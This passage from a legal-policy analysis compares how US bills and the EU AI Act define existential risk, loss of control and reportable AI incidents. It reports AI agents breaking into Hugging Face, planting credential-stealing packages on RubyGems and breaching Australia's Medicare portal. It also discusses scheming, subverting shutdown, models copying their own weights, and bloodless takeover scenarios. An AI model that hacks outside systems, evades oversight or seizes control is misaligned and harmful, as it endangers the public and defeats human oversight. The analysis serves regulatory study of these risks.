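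They interpreted the Act's definitions broadly. Besides deaths, they considered damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", which includes people losing control over their environment. They reasoned that a threat could kill relatively few people and still be catastrophic if it brought civil society to a halt. They also counted harms that build up slowly, such as those from the spread of AI through critical infrastructure.

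Willis and colleagues compared this approach with a definition from a paper submitted to the UN's disaster risk office, which sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. These figures are 200,000 times SB 53's casualty threshold and 10,000 times its damage threshold, yet the definition has similar problems. It seems to exclude gradual processes, and it leaves out harm to the stability of governments. Raising the casualty threshold may exclude ordinary accidents, but it doesn't make the definition cover a takeover that kills no one. The figures also don't separate new catastrophes from familiar causes of death, since cancer alone kills about 10 million people a year.

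The assessment's main conclusion about AI was that it makes other dangers worse. An asteroid or a nuclear weapon does physical damage itself, whereas AI mostly acts through people and other systems. For example, a faulty warning system might persuade a leader that a nuclear attack was under way, or a model might help someone design a pathogen, though that person would still need the skill and equipment to make it. Willis and colleagues thought there was too little evidence to conclude that AI's effects on these dangers would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

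They were more dismissive of global disempowerment. They wrote that its likelihood over a century was unknowable and that there was "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years. They described the scenarios as thought exercises rather than concerns based on evidence.

The assessment's support for its 30-year judgement looks thin. The footnote cites two works, one about AI consciousness and the other about whether language models gain new abilities suddenly. An AI system would not need to be conscious to take power, and abilities that improved steadily could become as dangerous as those that appeared suddenly. The assessment cautions elsewhere that low confidence in an estimate does not mean a low probability.

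Willis and colleagues also asked what an AI system would have to do after humans lost control of it for the result to count as a global catastrophe. Their own framework suggests that if people everywhere permanently lost control over their environment, that would already be a severe reduction in human capability, whatever the system did next.

### Missing probabilities

Congress had asked for estimates of likelihood, but Willis and colleagues decided not to make probabilities their main result. They argued that the evidence was too sparse, and that the six threats arise from such different processes that comparing them numerically would be more misleading than informative. For AI, they reported surveys of researchers, including a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at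 5%. They treated this figure as a record of opinion in the field.

The Act partly allows for this approach. It requires estimates for specific threats only where they are "reasonably feasible and credible", but it makes no such exception for the total risk from all threats. Willis and colleagues concluded that deep uncertainty prevented reliable assessment of four of the six threats, including AI, so any total would have been unreliable too.

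A clear definition may not be enough to make a law about existential risk work. The Act has one, since the meaning of extinction is well understood, but the government's chosen experts still could not say how likely AI was to cause it. If a private duty had depended on those experts finding a particular probability, it would probably not have applied to anyone.

### After the assessment

The evidence on loss of control has grown since 2024. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the other cases in California's complaint against OpenAI make it hard to describe loss of control as only a thought exercise, although they were temporary and don't establish that an AI system could take lasting power. RAND itself now publishes work on superintelligence, and *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* features a September 2026 paper on US strategy with the comment that a growing number of experts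 believe superintelligence is possible.

There is little public sign that the agencies have written the annexes or held the exercise, though they may not publish everything they do. The Act sets no deadline for the annexes. It counts the deadline for the exercise from the date of the annex, and the deadline for the final report from the date of the exercise, so the agencies can delay all three without missing a statutory deadline.

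Even prompt planning might have done little about AI. Willis and colleagues considered response and recovery "not applicable" to AI because it was too uncertain how it might cause a catastrophe. They recommended developing plans for risks with adequate evidence, and they rated the evidence on AI as poor.

FEMA's future is also in doubt. The Congressional Research Service reports in *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026) that President Trump called for dissolving the agency in its current form on the fourth day of his second term, and that a review council has since recommended changes to be phased in over two to three years. Unless Congress changes the schedule, the next assessment of existential risk is due in December 2033.

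### The definitions in S. 2938

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), on September 29, 2025. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, still listed it as proposed in February 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

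The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules set by its designers or operators
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
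- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is "harmful to humanity"

Only the last item requires any harm. The definition would cover both an AI system that nobody can ever shut down and a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French. It would almost certainly have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and it would not distinguish that attack from a permanent loss of control.

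A loss-of-control scenario is one kind of "adverse AI incident". The others are a risk that a US adversary will turn the system into a weapon, a threat to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior" (deceiving the system's designers or operators), an attempt at any of the listed incidents, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

The erosion clause is unusual because it can apply even if nobody dies or loses property. If AI systems made political surveillance so cheap that people stopped criticizing their government, the loss of liberty could qualify. The "and" in the clause might mean that civil liberties, competition and labour markets must all suffer together, but a later part of the bill mentions threats to competition and to civil liberties separately, which suggests that either would be enough. "Incident" is also an odd word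 for an erosion, since it normally means a single event. A developer could argue that a decline over ten years is not an incident, but the drafters probably would not have written "erosion" if they had meant only sudden losses.

The bill's definitions can be this broad because they have few legal consequences. The term "adverse AI incident" appears only once outside the definitions, in a requirement that the programme collect data on how likely such incidents are for a given system. Developers would not have to report an adverse incident and would face no penalty for causing one. If the same definition could trigger fines, as SB 53's can, developers would reasonably object to the clause about disobeying instructions.

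To count as "artificial superintelligence", an AI must have three characteristics or be easily modifiable to have all three. It can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and it may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". Because matching human performance is enough, the definition covers systems that many researchers would call human-level. It also depends partly on danger, whereas the definitions in some later proposals depend on capability alone.

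### Existential threats without a definition

The bill refers to existential risk twice. The programme must help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, exceed human control, "or pose existential threats to humanity". Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy must send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year. The plan must evaluate the potential for tested systems to "pose existential risks to humanity" and set out options for handling scenarios of imminent concern.

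The bill does not define either phrase or refer to the 2022 Act. The Secretary could borrow the Act's definition of existential risk, which covers only extinction, or its definition of existential threats, which arguably includes a blackout. The Secretary could also use Bostrom's definition, which includes permanent disempowerment. The choice might not matter much for the programme's work, since the bill separately lists systems that exceed human control. The department could study disempowerment under that heading even if it reserved "existential" for extinction. But neither heading requires it to find out whether a loss of control would be permanent.

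### Study and the deployment ban

Both texts make existential risk a subject for the government to study, and neither would require a company to act simply because its model posed such a risk. The 2022 Act places no other duties on companies, but S. 2938 would require developers to take part in the programme and, on request, give the Secretary what is needed to carry it out. This may include a system's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A developer that refused could not deploy the system, meaning release, sell or otherwise provide access to it outside the company. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

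The ban depends on whether the developer cooperates, not on test results. Suppose the department estimated from its tests that a model had a 10% chance of escaping human control and killing everyone. The department would have to report this to the developer and could recommend ways to contain the model, but a developer that had taken part and supplied everything requested could still release it. A company that refused to hand over the weights would be barred from releasing even a harmless model.

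The Secretary might respond that a company is not participating if it releases a model before the tests are finished. The bill does not define "participate", so this argument could succeed. It would be much harder to argue that participation includes obeying the department's containment protocols, because the bill calls them "recommended".

The computing threshold triggers the duty to cooperate, but the reference to existential threats could still widen what companies have to provide. Developers must supply the materials "necessary to carry out the program", and studying existential threats is one of the programme's tasks. If the department asked for evidence about whether a model resists being shut down, the developer could not refuse on the ground that the model was unlikely to hurt anyone.

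It is less clear when the duty begins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on the dangers of superintelligence, is enthusiastic about the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), but regrets that it requires no disclosure before a company trains a system or uses it internally. MIRI argues that a superintelligence would threaten everyone even before its release. The bill may reach somewhat further than MIRI suggests. Its definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", and the fine applies to withholding information as well as to unlawful deployment, so the Secretary could try to demand information about a system still in training. But the bill would not stop the company from training the system or using it internally, and the attack on Hugging Face came from models still in testing.

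There is a reasonable case for requiring study first. RAND's team had to rely on published literature and found little evidence. The Department of Energy could test the models directly and would report every year instead of every ten years. Its findings could give Congress a much better basis for deciding what to prohibit.

The bill's approach makes sense only if Congress would have time to act. The Secretary could not even change the 10^26 threshold without a joint resolution of Congress. If the tests revealed an imminent danger of extinction, the Secretary could offer Congress options, which the bill says may include nationalization. But the bill would give the Secretary no power to stop a cooperative developer from releasing the model until Congress passed another law.

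## The EU AI Act: systemic risk and irreversible harm

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets rules for many kinds of AI product and has a separate set for general-purpose AI models. The strictest of these apply to companies whose models pose "systemic risk". CSIS contrasts the casualty and damage thresholds in American bills with the EU's broader range of harms, which includes disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental damage. Although the Act's definition of systemic risk does not mention human extinction, it could cover several outcomes that SB 53 misses, because it has no casualty or damage threshold and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

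### The definition of systemic risk

*Article 3* of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from a model's developer through the companies that build on the model to their customers.

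The market impact can come from the models' reach, or from their negative effects on fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security or "the society as a whole". These effects may have happened already, or they may be ones that people could reasonably foresee. A decline over ten years could therefore qualify as easily as an explosion. Because foreseeable effects are enough, the definition can also apply before anyone is harmed.

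The definition requires a significant impact on the market, which looks odd in a rule about safety but probably excludes little. Extinction would certainly have such an impact. An AI system that took control and ran the economy would presumably have one too, even if profits rose, although a lawyer might argue that the market was unaffected if trade carried on as usual.

The words "specific to" may also exclude risks that older models already pose. Suppose an older, weaker model could already help someone design a pathogen. A company could argue that its new model's ability to give the same help is not a risk specific to the most advanced models, however many people the pathogen might kill.

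The Act's recitals explain what the legislators had in mind. *Recital 110*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might not do what people intend and that they might be unable to correct it. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The largest harm it describes is a chain reaction that might affect a whole community, a whole field of activity or "up to an entire city", which is a much smaller scale than all of humanity.

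A court need not treat a city as the upper limit, since the recital's list of risks is not exhaustive. But recitals impose no duties, and the definition itself does not mention control or alignment. Anyone enforcing the Act against a loss of control would have to argue that it falls under a phrase such as "public security" or "the society as a whole".

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

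The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes that step unnecessary for companies that sign it. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, contains ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

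- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The Code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, including self-replication, deception and power-seeking, but does not require any death, injury or damage. Because this description concerns what people can no longer do, it is closer to the worry about disempowerment than the definition in S. 2938, the Senate bill. That definition depends mainly on what an AI system does, and so includes trivial disobedience. Under the Code, a chatbot that answers in the wrong language would not normally count, because its developer can still retrain it or switch it off.

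The description still covers very different events. It could apply to losing control of one model for an afternoon, of a single copy that runs unnoticed on a rented server and does little, or of every important system permanently. The Code doesn't give the last of these its own category.

### Compounding and irreversible risks

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. The Code gives five types to consider, which match the Act's list from public health to society as a whole, and its examples include risks to democratic processes and from "concentration of power". To decide which of these risks are systemic, a signatory considers two sets of characteristics. The essential ones repeat the Act's requirements about high-impact capabilities, the market and the value chain. The contributing ones are whether a risk:

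- increases with a model's capabilities
- increases with a model's reach
- can materialize faster than people can respond
- can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions
- is difficult or impossible to reverse
- lets a few actors or events cause disproportionate harm

The fifth is the closest the Code comes to the permanence in Bostrom's definition of existential risk. It covers persistent changes that would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair, as well as those that are "permanently irreversible". It would therefore include both human extinction and damage to a national database that took ten years to rebuild.

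Irreversibility also has no fixed weight in deciding whether a risk is systemic. A risk must have the essential characteristics to qualify, whether or not it is reversible. Under some environmental treaties, the threat of irreversible harm is a reason for early action, but in the Code, irreversibility and compounding are two of six considerations. A signatory that found both in the same risk, such as a cyberattack that could lead to a permanent seizure of power, would have good reason to call the risk systemic. The Code would not require stricter safeguards because of those two features alone.

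### Scale and acceptable risk

Once a signatory has identified a systemic risk, it must write scenarios, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Unlike a developer under SB 53, it would therefore have to consider how much worse a pandemic that killed everyone would be than an accident that killed 60 people.

It could still do so roughly, because the Code accepts qualitative scores such as "moderate" or "critical", and a company could give both risks the higher score. That would be hard to defend, since one of the Code's principles is that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. But none of the Code's commitments singles out risks to all of humanity.

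The signatory must then decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it writes itself and must justify. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached, and the signatory must leave a safety margin. If the risks are unacceptable, the signatory must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced them.

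This is a much stronger commitment than anything in SB 53 or S. 2938. A signatory that found a 10% chance of its model escaping and killing everyone could not just report the figure and release the model. It would need criteria under which a 10% chance of extinction was acceptable, and a justification it was willing to show the regulator. The company still makes the first judgement, which is a weakness, so much depends on how critically the regulator reviews that justification.

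### Legal force and enforcement

The Code is voluntary. Following it does not amount to "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, and a company that refuses to sign must satisfy the Act's duties in some other way. The European Commission, the EU's executive, approved the Code and has said it will focus on whether signatories, which include OpenAI, keep to it. The Code's description of loss of control is therefore not law, but the Commission will use it when judging whether a company has obeyed the law.

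The regulator is the AI Office, part of the Commission. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand information, obtain access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have another year to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

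The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reported on the Commission's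 questions to the two companies.

Whether the Act covers such cases is disputed. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Lawyers mentioned in Constantin's article say this means the Act does not cover testing. If they are right, the gap matters a good deal for existential risk, because a model capable of taking power might do so before its developer tried to sell it. Signatories to the Code also agree to manage risks during development, but a voluntary commitment cannot extend the Act's scope.

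### Serious incidents

The Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents". It defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to any of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
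- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "irreversible" appears only here in the Act's definitions, and it narrows this one. A cyberattack that blacked out a country for three days would not meet the second item if engineers then restored the power, though it would meet the first if a patient died. The other three outcomes count even if they are reversible, and a single death is enough. SB 53 also requires a report of a single death if it results from a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights, but other deaths count only if the harm reaches the law's threshold for catastrophic risk.

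Loss of control is not on the list, partly for historical reasons, as Maarten Herbosch explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI. The Act at first covered only AI systems, which are products set up for some use. Legislators added the rules on models, the components inside those products, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and reused the definition of a serious incident without adapting it. The Commission's draft guidance on the definition does not help model providers, because it covers only high-risk AI systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

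OpenAI may have had no duty to report that hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining ground for reporting is harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects in the context of AI systems.

The Commission avoids this result in separate guidelines for model providers, which treat "serious cybersecurity breaches" as serious incidents. The Code does the same and gives signatories five days to report a breach, compared with two for an irreversible disruption of infrastructure and ten for a death. Neither document binds companies or courts, but LawAI finds the broader reading persuasive because the reporting duty is meant to inform the regulator of systemic risks. Both documents also give the example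 of a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

### The Medicare portal breach

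In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office.

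It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. If nobody was physically harmed and the portal kept working, the first two outcomes in the Act's definition are missing. Access to patients' records might infringe their privacy, but EU law does not obviously protect Australians' records on an Australian government system. Data is not physical property either. The duty to report would then depend on the phrase "serious cybersecurity breach", and OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious because its effects were minor. A regulator worried about loss of control would still want to hear about it, because an agent got into a government system, however minor the effects.

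The duty also applies only if the Act covers the model. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI argues that the attack was reportable partly because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly that month, also took part. Because that model brought the incident within the Act, OpenAI also had to report the internal model's role. An attack by the internal model alone might not have been reportable, though it would have been just as dangerous.

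Signatories to the Code must track near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss may also require them to update the model's risk report to the AI Office, but it has no separate reporting deadline. LawAI proposes extending the reporting duty to any event that materially increases one of the Code's specified risks, including loss of control. The duty would then cover a model's escape that caused no harm, which may be the best warning a regulator gets.

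### Extinction and sudden takeover

Sudden extinction fits easily into the EU scheme as a risk to assess in advance. An engineered plague would come under the Code's first specified risk, and an AI system that escaped and killed everyone would come under loss of control. Even without the Code, both are plainly risks to public health or safety.

The scheme also handles a bloodless takeover better than SB 53 does. A signatory would have to assess loss-of-control risks, including the possibility of an AI system permanently taking over a government's networks, however little damage the takeover caused.

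If the takeover happened, it might count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes irreversible disruption of the "management" of critical infrastructure as well as its operation. An AI system that permanently locked out the managers of the power grid would arguably have disrupted the grid's management, even if the power stayed on. This may be the one case in which the word "irreversible" covers something close to permanent disempowerment. The provision would be hard to use, because the provider would have to judge within two days that nobody would ever regain control. Even if that judgment was correct, the regulator could probably do little in response.

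A takeover by people is less certain to qualify. If a small group used an obedient model to seize power, humans could still direct the model, so the Code's description of loss of control would not apply. The group might use cyberattacks or manipulation, which signatories must assess. If it used neither, the closest risk listed in the Code would be concentration of power. The Code gives this only as an example of a risk to consider, and a signatory could conclude that its model did not pose it.

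### "The society as a whole"

Without the Code, a permanent loss of human influence would most naturally come under the last item in the Act's list, "the society as a whole". Courts tend to assume that each item in a list adds something, so this one should cover some harms that don't affect anyone's health, safety or rights. If AI systems made every important decision and no election could change what they did, people might still be healthy, secure and formally free to vote, but society would have lost the ability to govern itself. That loss would reasonably count as a negative effect on society as a whole.

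The phrase therefore probably covers permanent disempowerment, at least when one advanced model could foreseeably cause it. This is less certain when many models contribute, because under the Code each signatory assesses the risks from its own model. The Code recognizes interactions with other AI systems as a source of risk, but a provider could still argue that its model did not cause society's dependence on AI in general.

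It is also unclear whether plateauing, Bostrom's case in which progress stops for good, would count as a negative effect. A court that compared society before and after might find no deterioration. To find one, it would have to compare the world with a much better future that never happened, and nothing in the Act requires that comparison. The reference to the EU market also suggests that the legislators were thinking of European society as it exists now, not of everyone who might live later.

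The AI Office could reduce some of this uncertainty without new legislation. The Code requires signatories to consider relevant information from the Office and its panel of independent scientists when they list possible systemic risks. If either publicly identified a permanent loss of human influence as a risk to society as a whole, signatories would have to consider it. They could still conclude that the risk did not stem from their models, but they would have to describe to the Office how they reached that conclusion.

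## Federal bills of 2026: the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and the MONITOR Act

The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Neither SB 53 nor S. 2938 would let an American official stop a cooperative developer from releasing one, but three federal proposals from the second half of 2026 would allow this. The FRONTIER Act came in July, a draft bill by the AI company Anthropic leaked in October, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in December. The first two combine California's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage with a requirement that the risk be imminent. That requirement creates a new difficulty for irreversible harms.

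### California's threshold in a federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with two co-sponsors from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, describes it as part of a larger framework, the Great American AI Act. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending.

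The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as SB 53 does, including the single-incident requirement and the exclusion for lawful federal activity. One difference is that it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. SB 53's cyberattack category does not cover hackers who use a model to black out a city, but the federal definition would cover them if the model's help with the weapon was not publicly available.

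The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If better training methods let companies build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law. The Under Secretary could not change the casualty threshold.

The July bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. But most of the clause depends on the bill's own definition of catastrophic risk. A state could argue that it may still make companies disclose the risk of a takeover that causes no casualties and little damage, because that risk is not "catastrophic" under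 the federal definition.

### Weighing extinction against benefits

The bill goes beyond SB 53 by setting a standard for how much risk is acceptable. The standard applies to "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. The IVO assesses whether, with the developer's safeguards in place, a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both.

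Because magnitude matters, the test can distinguish an accident that kills 60 people from a pandemic that kills everyone, which SB 53's threshold cannot. The result depends heavily on who counts, however. Suppose a model should speed up medical research enough to save a million lives in the next few years, but has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing human extinction. If the IVO counts only lives, and only those of the eight billion people alive now, the expected loss is

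0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000

The benefits are larger, so the model passes. If the IVO also counts people who would be born later, the result changes. At 130 million births a year, discounted at 3% a year (a rate that US agencies have long used for costs and benefits), future people add the equivalent of about 4.3 billion lives. The expected loss rises to 1.23 million lives, and the model fails. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives and no discounting, the expected loss is a trillion lives.

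| Who counts | Expected lives lost | Result | Highest chance of extinction at which the model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 800,000 | Pass | 1 in 8,000 |
| Present people, and future people discounted at 3% a year | 1.23 million | Fail | 1 in 12,300 |
| Present and future people, without discounting | 1 trillion | Fail | 1 in 10 billion |

The first row is roughly right on Finneron-Burns's view of extinction, which holds that people who never exist cannot be wronged. Parfit's view supports the third row. An IVO that applied the third row literally could hardly approve any model, because nobody can show that a risk is below one in ten billion.

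Counting future people can also favour releasing a model. If the same model also improved pandemic defences enough to reduce the chance of extinction from other causes by two in 10,000, it would lower the total risk and pass in all three rows. The case for releasing it would then be stronger the more future people were counted.

The bill does not specify whether future people count. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, serious injuries and property, and someone who is never born has not died, so the first row is probably the more natural reading. A lawyer could reply that those harms only determine which risks qualify, and that nothing in the bill limits what counts toward a risk's "magnitude". The Under Secretary could settle this in the rules on how IVOs conduct assessments. Otherwise each IVO would have to choose, and two that agreed on every probability could still disagree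 about whether the model should pass. Developers would then have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

The test also sets no upper limit on risk. A 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths among people alive today. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so a company that expected its model to prevent nearly all deaths for 14 years could argue that the benefits outweighed the risk. An IVO would probably find that forecast implausible, but under the bill it could not reject the model just because a 10% chance of killing everyone is too high.

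The IVO's weighing of risks and benefits might leave out permanent disempowerment entirely. A bloodless takeover that damaged little property would fall outside the bill's definition, as it does outside SB 53's, so the IVO would have no harm to weigh against the benefits. An IVO could still point out that an attempted takeover might well go wrong and kill people, but it would then be counting the possible casualties rather than the loss of self-government.

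Failing the test has limited consequences. The IVO recommends corrective actions, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The bill fines developers who do not submit this description, but sets no fine for failing the test. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might make some recommendations binding. Otherwise, the main way to halt a model is an emergency order. An IVO must refer a failing model for such an order only if the catastrophic risk is imminent.

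### Reporting a loss of control

The FRONTIER Act drops SB 53's condition that a loss of control must cause death or bodily injury. It lists "loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident and requires developers to report one within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has happened.

The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified as a reportable incident if the models exceeded the computing threshold. The reporting duty applies whether or not a model has been released, and the report must state whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model. Members of the public could also submit reports. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could have reported it to the government before OpenAI did.

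A bloodless takeover would also be reportable, but the bill does not define "loss of control". The phrase could cover an agent that ignores one instruction and stops a minute later, or only an agent that nobody can stop. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes it to include any model that breaks out of its testing environment. That reading seems reasonable, because the definition of catastrophic risk mentions a model "evading control" of its developer. A company could object that the drafters used different words there because they meant something different.

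According to the post, the government would also learn a great deal under the bill but could act only on large events. After a report, the Under Secretary could order a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment. The federal government could use the bill to suspend the model only if it posed an imminent risk of 51 casualties or more than a billion dollars in damage. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted to add language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

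### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

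These powers are much stronger than anything in SB 53, and they cover unreleased models. They also do not depend on the balancing test, so the Secretary could halt a model whose benefits outweighed its risks. But if "imminent" has its ordinary meaning, the Secretary could halt a model that may injure 51 people next week but not one that has a 5% chance of killing everyone in four years' time.

The bill's definition leaves some room for a different answer. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or impending, but the harm need not be. A 5% chance of extinction in four years is arguably a risk that exists today. The Supreme Court read similar words this way in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a hazardous waste case, when it accepted that a threat can be present now even if people feel its effects later.

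That reading would make "imminent" almost redundant in the FRONTIER Act, because nearly every catastrophic risk that an official has identified is already present. Courts dislike interpretations that leave a word without effect. Other parts of the bill also treat imminence as urgency, such as the clause that lets the Secretary skip advance notice if the risk is too imminent to allow it. A developer challenging an order would have a good chance of persuading a judge that the harm must be fairly close in time.

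### Trahan's revised bill

Trahan released a new version in November 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement. They define this as the point when an AI can train a more powerful successor by itself, and warn that it might put AI development beyond human control.

The inclusion of recursive self-improvement is notable because the other categories all describe something that could directly kill people or destroy property. An AI that trains its successor does neither directly, and any disaster might come several generations of models later. How much the category adds will depend on whether the threshold applies to it. If a developer must still foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, recursive self-improvement is only one more way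 to cause the same harms. If not, the bill would treat a loss of control over AI development as catastrophic in itself.

The new version also lets states keep stronger laws. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the new version still has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not signed on, although Trahan is still talking to him. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations made binding standards their main request in a September letter to the Senate. They warned of "plausibly existential risks to humanity" but asked for government standards, independent testing and freedom for the states, not a legal definition of those risks.

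### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on October 16, 2026, after the company circulated it in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would also have to meet California's casualty or damage threshold and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

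Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for an order and prove its case, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, the model's users and the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary acts first, and a court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

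The complaint that the draft prices lives at about $20 million each, by setting 50 casualties beside $1 billion, doesn't seem very strong. The two figures are separate triggers and aren't added together, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither. US regulators also put a dollar value on preventing deaths when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and the Department of Transportation uses around $13 million. The FRONTIER Act's balancing test is more open to this criticism, because it would let a model's benefits, including economic ones, justify a risk to people's lives.

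Safety advocates were more worried that the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a developer would probably be harder to get than under existing law.

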